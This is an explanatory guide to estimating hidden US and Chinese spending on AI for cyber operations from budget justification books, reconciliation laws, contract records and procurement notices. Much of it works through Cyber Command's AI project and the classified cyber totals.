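# Reading defense budgets and procurement records for hidden spending on AI in cyber operations

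## What defense budgets and procurement records contain

A cyber operation is an action a government takes in or through computer networks to break into someone else's systems or to protect its own. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, such as searching program code for flaws or spotting intruders in network traffic. They rarely publish what they spend on it. But legislatures have to vote on military budgets and suppliers have to know what they are bidding for, so governments publish budget books, contract records and purchase notices from which an analyst can work out part of this spending.

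The United States publishes a defense budget that divides the total into thousands of lines, along with a database of contracts. China publishes a defense total with very little breakdown. Further detail on Chinese spending comes from notices of individual purchases, which never add up to a total.

### One dollar, from request to payment

Suppose that U.S. Cyber Command, the military command responsible for cyberspace operations, wants a dollar for software that looks for flaws in other software. The command puts the dollar in a justification book, the volume in which a US defense agency explains its yearly budget request to Congress, line by line. If the dollar is for research, it goes under a program element, the numbered budget line under which the Pentagon groups related research and development projects. The Pentagon's comptroller posts the unclassified books online, together with a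 summary volume such as the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

The Pentagon cannot spend the money it requests until Congress appropriates it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on appropriations describes how subcommittees of the House and Senate appropriations committees draft the defense bill, along with reports that explain their decisions and give the agencies instructions. Congress can enact more or less than the Pentagon requests. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the Pentagon asked for $142.0 billion for research and development. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026), the House passed $147.7 billion, a Senate committee recommended $140.5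 billion, and the final act provided $145.9 billion. Procurement rose from a request of $153.1 billion to $167.5 billion, while operation and maintenance fell from $295.7 billion to $294.4 billion. Anyone who reports a request as spending makes an error, and cannot know whether the figure is too high or too low until Congress publishes the final funding tables.

An enacted appropriation lets an agency enter into commitments that the Treasury pays later, as James Saturno explains in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Budget Authority* (2022). The White House budget office releases the money to the Department of Defense and posts its approvals online. The department publishes a baseline for any later shifts of money between budget lines, such as its *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2025).

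A dollar becomes obligated when an official signs a contract or places an order, creating a legally binding agreement that will lead to payment now or later (Treasury Department, 2025). USAspending, the government's public spending database, lists obligations to outside firms by contract. According to its *Federal Spending Guide* (2023), agencies enter a negative obligation when, for example, a project costs less than they expected, so a contract's total can shrink after an analyst records it. The payment, called an outlay, comes last. Most agencies have had to report outlays on their awards only since fiscal year 2022, so for older contracts the obligation is usually the best available figure.

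These stages do not all fall in the same year. Money expires if an agency does not obligate it in time, as the Congressional Budget Office explains, but the time allowed varies. Research and procurement money stays usable for several years, and figures from GAO, Congress's audit office, show that the Pentagon obligates only part of it in the first. The Pentagon entered fiscal year 2026 with $382.4 billion from earlier acts that it could still commit. A contract from that autumn may well draw on a budget line that Congress approved a year or two before, so the difference between one year's budget and the same year's contracts means very little.

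Stopgap laws add to the delay. The one that took effect in November 2025 barred the Pentagon from using 2026 money to start new research programs, so a new AI project in the 2026 request had to wait for the full-year act of February 3, 2026. Congress cleared another stopgap to run from the start of fiscal year 2027 to December 11, 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*.

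Most US military cyber money comes through three kinds of appropriation. Operation and maintenance covers running costs such as software licenses, cloud services and civilian staff. Research and development pays for building and testing new systems, and procurement buys finished equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Cyber Command reports that Congress gave the command $1.6 billion for operation and maintenance, $1.0 billion for research and development and $109.7 million for procurement for fiscal year 2025. An AI tool can start as a research project and later become a subscription under operation and maintenance, where budget records may no longer list it by name.

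Agencies normally fund a procurement in full at the outset but tend to fund research in installments over two or more years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement. A research contract can therefore have a large ceiling value, the most it may ever pay, when the government has committed only the first installment.

Congress can also fund the Pentagon outside this yearly cycle, through a special budget law called a reconciliation act. A July 2025 act gave the Pentagon $152.3 billion, available through fiscal year 2029. The Pentagon then presented about $113 billion of it as part of its 2026 request, although the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress had already enacted the money in fiscal year 2025. Adding the act's full funding to the Pentagon's 2026 grand total therefore counts that $113 billion twice.

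### Four places to look

In the justification books, officials describe in prose what a project is for and give planned sums before any contract exists. The books leave out the contents of classified accounts, which are budget lines detailed only in a secret annex, though their totals may be public. The Pentagon has historically requested funding for its classified cyber programs through such an annex while counting them in its published cyber totals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025).

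Outsiders can see part of such secret volumes for only one year, fiscal 2013. In August 2013 *The Washington Post* published tables from the intelligence agencies' budget request for that year, which Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked. The tables give budgets for single agencies and programs, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013) described them as far more detailed than any earlier release. However, the newspaper withheld about 90% of the volume, and even the precise figures are amounts requested, which may differ from what Congress later approved or the agencies spent.

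The US contract database USAspending lists agreements between the government and firms, some of the subcontracts beneath them, and the umbrella agreements under which agencies place later orders. Each contract record gives the firm, the amount, and codes for the industry and the product. Analysts can often link a record to the budget account that funded it, but some awards have no such link. Government employees' pay never appears as an award, which is a serious omission because soldiers and civil servants do much of the work in this field.

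For China, the main source is the procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. The PLA posts many of its tenders (invitations to bid) and award notices on its own procurement websites. Award notices name the winner and sometimes the price. Tenders can be technically specific because bidders need to know what to build, but they have no justification book or program element to show how the purchase fits into a larger plan. The most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear.

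### An overlap of three sets

The analyst is looking for spending that goes to AI, cyber operations and offense all at once. Of these three categories, budget offices regularly total only cyber spending, and even that has no fixed boundary. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's "cyber budget" is a colloquial name for everything related to cyberspace, and it may include AI programs that lack the word "cyber" in their titles. For fiscal year 2027, one article in the trade outlet MeriTalk reported a request of nearly $20.5 billion for "cyberspace activities", while another gave $11.3 billion for "cyber-related activities". The two totals presumably cover different accounts, and an analyst should find out which ones before comparing either total with another year's.

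AI is even harder to define. The narrowest definition covers only projects that officials have labeled as AI. A wider one covers all software that uses machine learning, which learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by programmers. The widest adds the chips that run the software and the data used to train it. Each definition includes everything in the one before, so the spending estimate can only rise as the definition widens.

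Some invented figures show by how much. Imagine a cyber unit with $100 million. It spends $5 million on a project with "AI" in the title, entirely for offense; $30 million on a platform that finds software flaws and uses machine learning to rank them; $40 million on processors, storage and data; and $25 million on staff and conventional software. Attackers and defenders share the platform and the hardware equally. The unit's offensive AI spending, in millions of dollars, is then any of the following:

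| What counts as AI | Shared lines in full | Half of each shared line | Wholly offensive lines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named AI projects | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All software that uses machine learning | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| The same, plus chips and data | 75 | 40 | 5 |

The answer ranges from $5 million to $75 million, although the unit's spending is the same in every case. The second row also depends on how much of the platform an analyst counts. If the ranking component makes up only a fifth of the platform, the analyst could count $6 million instead of $30 million, and the first figure in that row would fall from $35 million to $11 million.

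The narrow definition is the easiest to apply, but an agency can raise the total without spending more by relabeling an old analytics project as AI. The middle definition is probably closest to what most readers have in mind. It is also the hardest to measure, because a budget line for a platform seldom shows the share spent on machine learning. The widest definition includes hardware that the buyer would have needed anyway.

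### Offense, defense and tools that serve both

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on cyberspace operations, US military doctrine defines offensive operations as those that project power by applying force in and through cyberspace. Defensive operations protect the Pentagon's systems or other friendly ones. A third category covers building, securing and running the Pentagon's own networks, and it is the easiest of the three to recognize in a budget.

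Defensive operations can take place outside the defender's own networks. Under the policy of "defend forward", US forces try to disrupt hostile activity at its source, which may mean disrupting an adversary's network. Such an operation is defensive in purpose but looks like an attack in its effect on the adversary's machines. An analyst has to choose either purpose or effect as the test and apply it consistently, because the two would classify some teams differently.

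Tools are harder than operations to classify as offensive or defensive. A tool that searches for software flaws reads the code, tries inputs that might break it, and ranks the failures by how much an intruder could do with each, whether an attacker or a defender is using it. The defender then repairs the flaw, while the attacker writes an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to get in. Cyber Command's AI plans list "vulnerabilities and exploits" as a single area of focus. Its operational arm, the Cyber Mission Force, includes teams that carry out operations for military commanders and teams that protect networks, so a purchase for the whole force covers both offense and defense.

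Breaking into a foreign network to copy files takes much the same tools as breaking in to disable it, but espionage does not apply force, so on a strict reading of the doctrine it is not an offensive operation. An analyst who wants to count all spending on intrusion still has to include espionage, and so has to examine the intelligence budgets, where public records are thinnest.

### Military money and intelligence money

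In the United States, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) share a base at Fort Meade, Maryland, and are led by the same officer, but their funding differs. The defense appropriations described above fund Cyber Command and the cyber branches of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, relies heavily on intelligence money, though the Pentagon's cyberspace operations request also includes funds for it.

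That intelligence money comes from two budgets, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on intelligence budgeting. The National Intelligence Program, overseen by the Director of National Intelligence, pays for the whole of the Central Intelligence Agency and for work that serves more than one department or agency. The Military Intelligence Program, overseen by a Pentagon under secretary, pays for needs particular to the military. The two overlap. Military program money may sustain or enlarge national systems, some projects have received money from both programs, and, according to the primer, all nine of the Pentagon's intelligence organizations draw on both.

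The government publishes one total for each of the two intelligence programs and keeps nearly all the detail secret. The fiscal year 2027 request for the National Intelligence Program was $81.9 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The request for the Military Intelligence Program was $50.0 billion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. The law requires the first disclosure, and the Pentagon makes the second voluntarily. An analyst cannot simply add these totals to the defense budget, because the public defense bill already includes the amounts from its classified annex, spread across ordinary-looking accounts.

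China separates its cyber forces more sharply. The PLA's Cyberspace Force took over the cyber units of the former Strategic Support Force in April 2024 and answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Two civilian ministries are separate from it and have their own budgets and procurement offices: the Ministry of State Security, responsible for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. PLA tenders therefore cover only one of the three buyers, and an analyst who finds little offensive AI in them learns almost nothing about the Ministry of State Security.

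### The order of work

An estimate should begin with a written definition of what counts, because a definition chosen after seeing the figures tends to fit them. The analyst next searches the justification books for named lines, which give a minimum for the estimate. Subtracting every itemized line from a published total then leaves a residual, which is the most that any classified account within that total can hold. Contracts come after the budget lines because they are easier to trace once program names and accounts are known. The analyst examines Chinese procurement notices at the same stage, though these have no corresponding public budget lines. Each record is then sorted by whether it concerns AI, cyber and offense. The correction for bias must come last, because only then does the analyst know which kinds of record are missing and whether their absence has raised or lowered the total.

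## Finding the AI lines in the Pentagon's cyber budget

The Congressional Research Service explains that each of Cyber Command's three appropriations has its own justification book. The command's AI project is in the research book. The comptroller's website has a research volume for each agency, and the file names follow a pattern. For example, "RDTE CYBERCOM PB 2025" is Cyber Command's research, development, test and evaluation (RDTE) volume in the President's Budget (PB) for 2025. Changing the agency or year in the name can lead to another volume, such as "RDTE TJS PB 2027", the Joint Staff's part of the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026).

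### From the summary table to the contract

A research book opens with the R-1, a summary table with a row for each program element. The comptroller also publishes an R-1 for the whole Pentagon. The 2027 edition, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), lists six program elements for Cyber Command. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Program element | 2025 actual | 2026 annual act | 2026 reconciliation plan | 2027 request |
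|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0306250JCY Cyber Operations Technology Support | 519.9 | 473.4 | 776.4 | 1,303.1 |
| 0208085JCY Robust Infrastructure and Access | 127.4 | 88.5 | 61.0 | 155.6 |
| 0208086JCY Cyber Training Environment | 149.1 | 125.0 | – | 120.8 |
| 0208097JCY Cyber Command and Control | 96.9 | 85.8 | – | 86.0 |
| 0208099JCY Data and Unified Platform | 91.6 | 83.0 | – | 84.7 |
| 0208059JCY CYBERCOM Activities | 35.7 | 30.2 | – | 31.7 |
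| Total | 1,020.6 | 886.0 | 837.4 | 1,781.9 |

The first two digits of an element's number give its broad category (03 is intelligence and communications). The letters at the end identify the organization: JCY is Cyber Command, F the Air Force, A the Army, and E the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). None of the six titles mentions AI. A search of the summary table for "artificial intelligence" finds nothing from Cyber Command, even though its AI project is inside 0306250JCY.

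Each element has an exhibit called the R-2, which follows the summary table. It gives the cost of every project in the element for the past, current and requested years, and usually a forecast for four more. It also briefly describes the mission and compares the budget with what officials had planned a year earlier. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024) for Cyber Command shows that officials had planned to request $65.9 million for CYBERCOM Activities in 2025 but requested $35.7 million. The exhibit has separate rows for congressional cuts, transfers and reprogramming, but officials left all of them empty and entered the whole $30.2 million reduction as "Budget Year Realignment". An analyst can conclude that Congress did not make the cut, but cannot see where the money went.

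The R-2A exhibit covers a single project and has most of the useful prose. Under "Accomplishments/Planned Programs", officials describe what they did with the past year's money and what they intend to do with the next year's. The work described can be quite different from what the title suggests. For example, CYBERCOM Activities includes an entry called "HQ Engineering and Analytic Support", which an analyst sorting by title would file under administration. According to its description, the work helps the command develop and deploy offensive and defensive effects, and it includes a targeting strategy meant to identify potential cyber targets.

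The contract details come last. A project's acquisition strategy describes how the agency plans to buy, and a cost exhibit called the R-3, where the book has one, lists suppliers, contract types, award dates and yearly amounts. Cyber Command planned to hold an open competition for the AI project and use three kinds of agreement, according to HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, a page in a commercial database of government budgets. Fixed-price contracts set the price in advance, while under cost-plus contracts the government pays the supplier's costs plus a fee. The third kind, other transaction agreements, are outside ordinary contract rules, and agencies often use them for prototypes.

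### What the $903.0 million request covers

For 2026 the Pentagon requested $903.0 million for 0306250JCY. HigherGov summarizes seven projects under that number, and two of them are plainly offensive. Cyber Weapons/Tools and its companion for "hard targets" fund payloads, exploits and implants. A payload is the part of an attack that does the damage or collects the data, and an implant is software left behind to keep access to a system. Other projects fund sensors that monitor networks in Guam and elsewhere in the Pacific for intruders, or connect tools that the military services developed separately.

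Artificial Intelligence (project CY50H1) is one of the seven. Its $5 million was 0.6% of the element's request. AI also appears elsewhere in the element. The Data and Analytics project, which looks for weaknesses in the Pentagon's own networks, buys licenses for commercial data tools and runs pilots of AI services. Officials also want the weapons projects to automate operations that rely on intelligence, though "automate" may or may not mean machine learning. So $5 million is the minimum for AI in this element's 2026 request. The true figure was almost certainly higher, but the project descriptions are too brief to estimate the rest.

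### The project called Artificial Intelligence for Cyberspace Operations

The project grew out of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2023, in which Congress told Cyber Command and several Pentagon offices to write a five-year plan for adopting AI in cyber operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget*. The command then set up an AI task force in the Cyber National Mission Force, its elite operational unit. The 2026 request was for 90-day pilots in which the unit would try a commercial or government tool on a real operational problem and then keep it or drop it. Some of the money was for common data standards, so that the command could label the data it collects and use it with machine learning.

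For 2027 the command asked for $138 million, as reported in Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations*. The forecast was $124 million for 2028, $50 million for 2029 and $47 million for 2030. The budget documents list four purposes:

- **Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.** Tools would process large datasets and track adversaries, in support of both offense and defense.
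- **Offensive operations.** AI would help choose and study targets, automate planning, and work out which systems a mission depends on. Officials want to shorten the time from picking a target to acting on it, and to give commanders more options.
- **Defensive operations.** AI would speed up the analysis of malicious software on "hunt forward" missions, in which US teams look for intruders on partner countries' networks.
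- **Shared foundations.** These include model training, checks on the reliability of AI systems, staff skills, and agents built on language models.

Breaking Defense reported a single sum for all four purposes. If each received a quarter, offense would get $34.5 million. The intelligence and foundation money serves both offense and defense, so adding half of it would bring offense to $69 million. The equal split is an assumption, and an analyst who uses it should label it as one. The documents do show that Cyber Command asked for public, unclassified research money to use AI in offensive operations, which is more than most budget lines reveal.

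The command also planned to copy its AI task force across the organization, give staff access to large language models at several classification levels, and add AI to its training courses.

### Why 2,660% misleads

The percentage is correct, since $138 million is 27.6 times $5 million. The problem is mostly with the $5 million. DefenseScoop and Perez, writing for MeriTalk, both reported that Cyber Command created the project by moving money from its operation and maintenance budget to its research budget. The $5 million transfer gave the command no additional money. An analyst who read only the research budget book would see a new AI project and might mistake it for new activity.

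A reader can catch a transfer like this by looking for a matching decrease in the operation and maintenance book for the same year. Those books include a table of increases and decreases, with separate rows for transfers.

The small base also leaves out any AI work that the command paid for under other names. If it spent a further $25 million on AI in other projects in 2026, and the AI project absorbed all of that work in 2027, AI spending would have risen from $30 million to $138 million, or 360%. That is still a large increase, but only about a seventh of the percentage in the headline.

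But the transfer accounts for at most $5 million of the $138 million requested for 2027. The other $133 million has to be new money, money from other projects, or existing work under a new label. According to the summary table, the Pentagon had $1,249.8 million for 0306250JCY in 2026, counting reconciliation money, and asked for $1,303.1 million in 2027, an increase of $53.2 million. If one project grows by $133 million while the whole element grows by $53 million, the rest of the element must shrink by about $80 million. Either the command planned to cut other projects, or the 2026 total already contained AI money beyond the $5 million request.

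### Adding the reconciliation money

The second explanation is at least partly right, because Congress gave Cyber Command a much larger sum for AI outside the annual budget. Section 20005 of the July 2025 reconciliation act (Public Law 119-21) appropriates $250 million "for the expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort", available until September 30, 2029. That is fifty times the 2026 request. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the text as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025). It is worth reading the law itself, because AGORA's summary puts the section's AI funding at $1,219 million, but the five items it lists add up to $1,019 million.

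The act does not assign the $250 million to a program element. Normally, a committee report or explanatory statement ties each sum to a budget line, but Congress published none with this act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Earlier drafts would have required the Pentagon to report its spending plan line by line. Congress dropped that requirement after the Senate's parliamentarian reportedly advised that parts of it would break the Byrd Rule, which limits what a reconciliation bill may contain.

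The Pentagon later wrote a plan anyway, the Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan*. ("Mandatory" is the budget term for money provided outside the annual appropriations acts.) The plan assigns all $16.0 billion of section 20005 to fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 96% of it to 2026, and nothing to 2027 through 2029. Officials wrote that some contract awards would come in later years, so the money may reach suppliers more slowly than the table suggests.

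The trend depends on the timing of the $250 million. The next table, in millions of dollars, adds it to the AI project's figures, first all in 2026 and then split equally over the four years from 2026 to 2029.

| Fiscal year | Annual budget only | $250 million all in 2026 | $250 million over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 | 255 | 67.5 |
| 2027 | 138 | 138 | 200.5 |
| 2028 | 124 | 124 | 186.5 |
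| 2029 | 50 | 50 | 112.5 |
| 2030 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Total | 364 | 614 | 614 |

If the Pentagon follows its plan, Cyber Command's identifiable AI money falls by 46% between 2026 and 2027, from $255 million to $138 million. If it spreads the money evenly, the amount roughly triples. Neither change is close to a rise of 2,660%. Based on the plan, the first column of adjusted figures is the better record of when the money became available, but the timing of actual work is probably closer to the second. The five-year total is the safest figure to quote because it does not depend on timing, though most of it is a request and forecasts that Congress may change.

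It is not entirely clear what the $250 million covers, because "lines of effort" is a broad phrase. The command could spend part of the money on software subscriptions or staff instead of research, so the table shows money for AI at Cyber Command, some of which may never pass through the project itself. The decline after 2028 is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the command expects to do less, or that funding for tools will move to the operation and maintenance budget, the reverse of what happened to the project's first $5 million.

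### The sum for offensive cyber operations

Section 20009 of the reconciliation act, which covers US forces in the Indo-Pacific region, also funds offensive cyber operations. The usual figure is $1 billion, but Defense One's *Pentagon gets millions for cyber in GOP reconciliation act* (2025) put it at $1 million.

The Pentagon's table supports the larger figure. It assigns $837.4 million of reconciliation money to Cyber Command's research lines, of which at most $250 million can be the AI money. At least $587.4 million must therefore come from other parts of the act, and a $1 million provision could hardly explain that. The table does not link the money to particular provisions, so this evidence is strong but only circumstantial. Defense One's list also misdescribed a $90 million pool as cybersecurity support for contractors, when the law splits it between that support and two other programs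 for small businesses. An analyst who needs the figure should cite section 20009 directly.

None of the $1 billion belongs in the AI trend, because Congress provided it for offensive operations in general, though some of it may well pay for AI. It could be recorded as an upper limit on further offensive AI spending from that provision, but adding it to the $614 million would combine general offensive funding with money meant for AI.

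### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

On June 15, 2026, the armed services committees of both chambers reported their versions of the annual defense authorization act: the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 8800* (2026). An authorization act sets policy and recommends amounts but provides no money. As long as the Pentagon operates under the current stopgap law, the $138 million is still a request. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies close to the previous year's rate of spending, so an analyst should not yet count any of the increase as money Cyber Command has.

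The 2027 request for 0306250JCY is $1,303.1 million, all of it in the column for ordinary annual appropriations. None of it is reconciliation money, although the Pentagon asked for $124.9 billion in mandatory research money elsewhere in the same table. Whether Congress passes another reconciliation act should therefore not directly change this line.

### Following one line across the years

An analyst who reads a budget request as spending can be far off. For program element 0306250JCY, the Pentagon requested $617.6 million for 2025. HigherGov lists $505.4 million as the enacted amount, and the 2027 summary table gives $519.9 million as the actual amount, which makes the request 19% higher than the actual figure. Even the "actual" figure is the amount the Pentagon had authority to commit, not the amount it paid out.

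Comparing a request with an enacted sum causes more trouble, especially in years with reconciliation money. The element's 2027 request of $1,303.1 million is 175% higher than the $473.4 million in the 2026 annual act, but 4% higher than the 2026 total of $1,249.8 million, which includes reconciliation money. The 4% figure is much closer to the truth, but it still compares a request with money already granted.

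The 2026 figures can be misread in a similar way. The request was $903.0 million and the annual act provided $473.4 million, but the request may have included reconciliation money that the Pentagon expected to receive. An analyst has to find out which columns went into the request before concluding that Congress cut the element almost in half.

The "Mandatory" column in the Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement for the 2026 act covers only the first batch of money in the Pentagon's reconciliation plan. Amounts in brackets show money that Congress expected but had not yet received a line-by-line plan for. Someone who copies only the figures without brackets may understate the total.

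Renamed and renumbered lines are the hardest problem, because misreading them leaves no obvious trace. Before the 2025 budget, Cyber Command gave almost all its research projects new codes. CYBERCOM Activities changed from CY04 to CY59A1. The row for CY59A1 shows nothing in 2024 and $35.7 million in 2025, so the project looks new. But the row for CY04, just below it, shows $65.5 million in 2024 and nothing afterwards. The two rows cover one activity, whose budget fell by 45%. The budget book has a page that matches old codes with new ones, and an analyst should check it first when a project looks new.

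The line numbers in the summary table change every year, so they can't be used to track a program over time. Cyber Operations Technology Support was line 257 in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Budget Estimates* (2023), line 270 a year later and line 293 in the 2027 table. The program element number is much more stable, but it can appear more than once in the same table. In the 2025 request, 0306250JCY had three rows, for prototypes, systems already in use, and software. A reader who counted only the largest row, $479.7 million, would have missed $137.9 million in the other two.

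Titles and short codes also vary. In the same 2025 book, 0208099JCY is "Data and Unified Platform" in the summary table and "Cloud & Unified Platform" in the table of contents. The code CY01 once referred to the Cyber Training Environment in the research book, but it is also a line in Cyber Command's procurement book, part of the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025). Matching the two books on that code alone would join unrelated purchases.

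An element can also change owners. In the 2020 budget, 0306250F was an Air Force element that funded tools for Cyber Command's own operational teams. HigherGov's chart for 0306250JCY, which has the same digits but Cyber Command's suffix, shows zero for every year from 2014 to 2023. Those zeros mean only that the money was not under Cyber Command's suffix. It is safest to search for the digits without the letters and then check that the descriptions match.

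### Cyber projects in other agencies' books

That Air Force element also shows what to look for in budget books that don't use the label "cyber". *Cyber Operations Technology Development*, its budget exhibit for 2020, includes an entry called "Joint Access Platforms", a name that doesn't suggest hacking. According to the description, the money supported capabilities that the Cyber Mission Force used "to access targets and retrieve data". Officials classified the details and gave a telephone number at Cyber Command for anyone with a need to know them.

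An analyst would find this entry by searching for terms that describe what the work does and who uses it, such as "access", "payload", "vulnerabilities", "non-kinetic" and "Cyber Mission Force". The analyst would have to read each hit, because "access" also appears in projects about roads and radio spectrum, but this search finds entries that searching project titles for "cyber" would miss.

Cyber Command's current budget book includes a project called MDDE. HigherGov describes it as developing non-kinetic cyber capabilities to restrict an adversary's movement and disrupt its communications, with about one new capability produced per quarter. According to the same Air Force exhibit, the abbreviation stands for "Missile Defeat and Defense Enhancement". A reader who knew only the full name would probably take it for a missile defense program.

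Program names can also help an analyst trace work from one agency's budget book to another's. Cyber Command's integration project pays to turn prototypes from Constellation, a DARPA program, into operational tools, so an analyst can search DARPA's volume for "Constellation" to look for the earlier research. DARPA's line numbers are little help in tracing work from 2025 to 2026. Its element for information and communications technology had $353.0 million in 2025 and nothing in 2026, when new elements with titles such as "Access and Awareness" appeared. DARPA's total rose from $4.4 billion to $4.8 billion, including reconciliation money, so the missing line looks like a reorganization rather than an end to the research.

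The Army often budgets cyber work under another specialty. For 2026, it requested $15.3 million in an element on electronic warfare, which is the use of radio signals to detect, jam or deceive an enemy. According to HigherGov's *Electronic Warfare Cyber Advanced Technology*, the money was partly for cyber tools that troops can use in the field. Another Army element, described in HigherGov's *Intel Cyber Development*, pays for cyber operations technology as part of intelligence collection. An analyst who searched only the communications and networking lines would miss both elements.

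Searching for the AI label has the opposite problem, because the label can disappear while the work continues. Three Army elements with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles had a total of $68.2 million in 2026, and the Army requested nothing for any of them in 2027. The Army is unlikely to have stopped this research altogether in a year when the Pentagon was pushing AI so hard, and some of the work has probably moved to elements named for weapons or equipment. The analyst cannot confirm this from the summary table alone and has to look for the old project descriptions in the new budget book.

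The budget lines for the Pentagon's central AI office show a similar break. The main element that carries the office's name fell from $330.3 million in 2025 to $14.1 million in 2026, while the neighboring "Alpha-1 Development Activities" rose from $48.5 million to $645.9 million. Some of the office's work may have moved there, but without the project descriptions, it is unclear whether the drop is a cut or the rise is new AI spending. Neither title mentions cyber, so identifying any cyber share would also require searching those descriptions.

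A budget element can have the right label and still reveal very little. *AF Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (2017), an Air Force budget exhibit for fiscal year 2018, covers a research element for offensive cyber tools. But the Air Force ran many of the element's activities as special access programs, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary classification. The public exhibit therefore gives the element's purpose and cost but leaves out much of what the Air Force was building.

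## Estimating what sits inside classified and shared accounts

The Air Force's budget line for offensive cyber tools is one of many with a public cost and mostly hidden contents. Spending on AI in cyber operations can also be hidden in other ways. Sometimes the money is in one armed service's budget but goes directly to another agency, so the amount is public but the recipient is not. In other cases, an agency buys computing for many users, and nobody publishes the share that goes to cyber work.

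An analyst usually cannot recover the missing figure in any of these cases, but can often work out the smallest and largest values it could have.

### A public total with hidden contents

The Pentagon's research budget has a row called "Classified Programs". The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) lists a request of $43.9 billion for that row in 2026, with about $36.5 billion in the annual request and $7.5 billion in reconciliation money. The total is 24% higher than in 2025, or 3% higher without the reconciliation money, but readers can't calculate from it how much pays for cyber work.

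The Pentagon's information technology and cyber overview for 2026 labels all cyber spending as classified. According to GovWin IQ's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights* (2025), a review for companies that sell to the government, officials divided a request of $66.1 billion into four categories: $32.5 billion for ordinary unclassified IT systems, $16.7 billion for unclassified national security systems, $2.6 billion for "Classified IT" and $14.3 billion for "Classified Cyber."

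The label makes the cyber budget look more secret than it is, because the $14.3 billion total also covers unclassified programs, such as those in Cyber Command's justification books. An analyst who took the label literally might add those programs to the total and count them twice.

### Two totals for the same year

The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) gives a higher cyber total for 2026, $15.1 billion, which the Congressional Research Service also uses. GovWin IQ points out that the technology overview excludes reconciliation money, but the breakdown makes it unlikely that the higher total includes it. The amounts are in billions of dollars, and the first research figure comes from subtraction.

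| Portfolio | Technology and cyber overview | Defense Budget Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Cyberspace operations | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Cyber research and development | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 14.3 | 15.1 |

The whole gap is in cybersecurity, which includes encryption equipment and the protection of contractors' networks. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) lists two large cyber items in the reconciliation request. One is $1.0 billion for "Classified Cyber", which officials describe only as a priority classified effort. The other is $500 million for Cyber Command's AI work, twice what Congress later provided.

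Allowing for rounding, the gap is between $0.7 billion and $0.9 billion, which does not match $1.0 billion, $500 million or their sum. The AI money would also belong under cyberspace operations, where the two documents agree. Reconciliation money therefore does not seem to explain the gap, though smaller items elsewhere in that request might account for part of it. More likely, officials defined cybersecurity differently in the two documents or used figures from different dates.

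An analyst who mixes the two series can find either growth or decline. The Congressional Research Service compared $15.1 billion with the $14.5 billion requested for 2025 and found growth of 4.1%. GovWin IQ compared $14.3 billion with the $13.4 billion enacted for 2025 and found growth of 7.2%. Comparing $14.3 billion with the 2025 request gives a fall of about 1%. The choice of total matters little for offensive AI, because nearly all offensive work should be under cyberspace operations.

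### Subtracting the known lines

For 2026 the residual method works as follows.

1. The total for cyberspace operations is $5.4 billion.
2. About $2.6 billion of this is for Cyber Command. The other $2.8 billion is for the military services, the Joint Staff, the NSA and several other defense organizations.
3. The Congressional Research Service identifies two parts of the command's money: $314 million for its headquarters and $1.3 billion for the Cyber Mission Force. Subtracting both from $2.6 billion leaves a residual of $986 million, or about $1 billion.
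4. The floor is the sum of the lines that officials have named as AI. In the 2026 request, that means the command's $5 million AI project.
5. The ceiling is the floor plus the whole residual, or $991 million. (This is the upper limit of an estimate and has nothing to do with a contract's ceiling value.)

The estimate ranges from $5 million to about $1 billion, and even the upper end is less exact than it looks. The $2.6 billion and $1.3 billion figures are both rounded to the nearest $100 million, so the true residual could be anywhere from $0.89 billion to $1.09 billion. Rounding alone could therefore move the upper end by $100 million in either direction, which is twenty times the value of the AI project.

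Actual spending is almost certainly higher than the floor. In its 2026 overview, the Department of Defense lists AI and machine learning first among its key investments in cyberspace operations. Officials planned to use AI to hunt for intruders and to carry out "cyber effects operations" on a larger scale, but gave no spending amounts.

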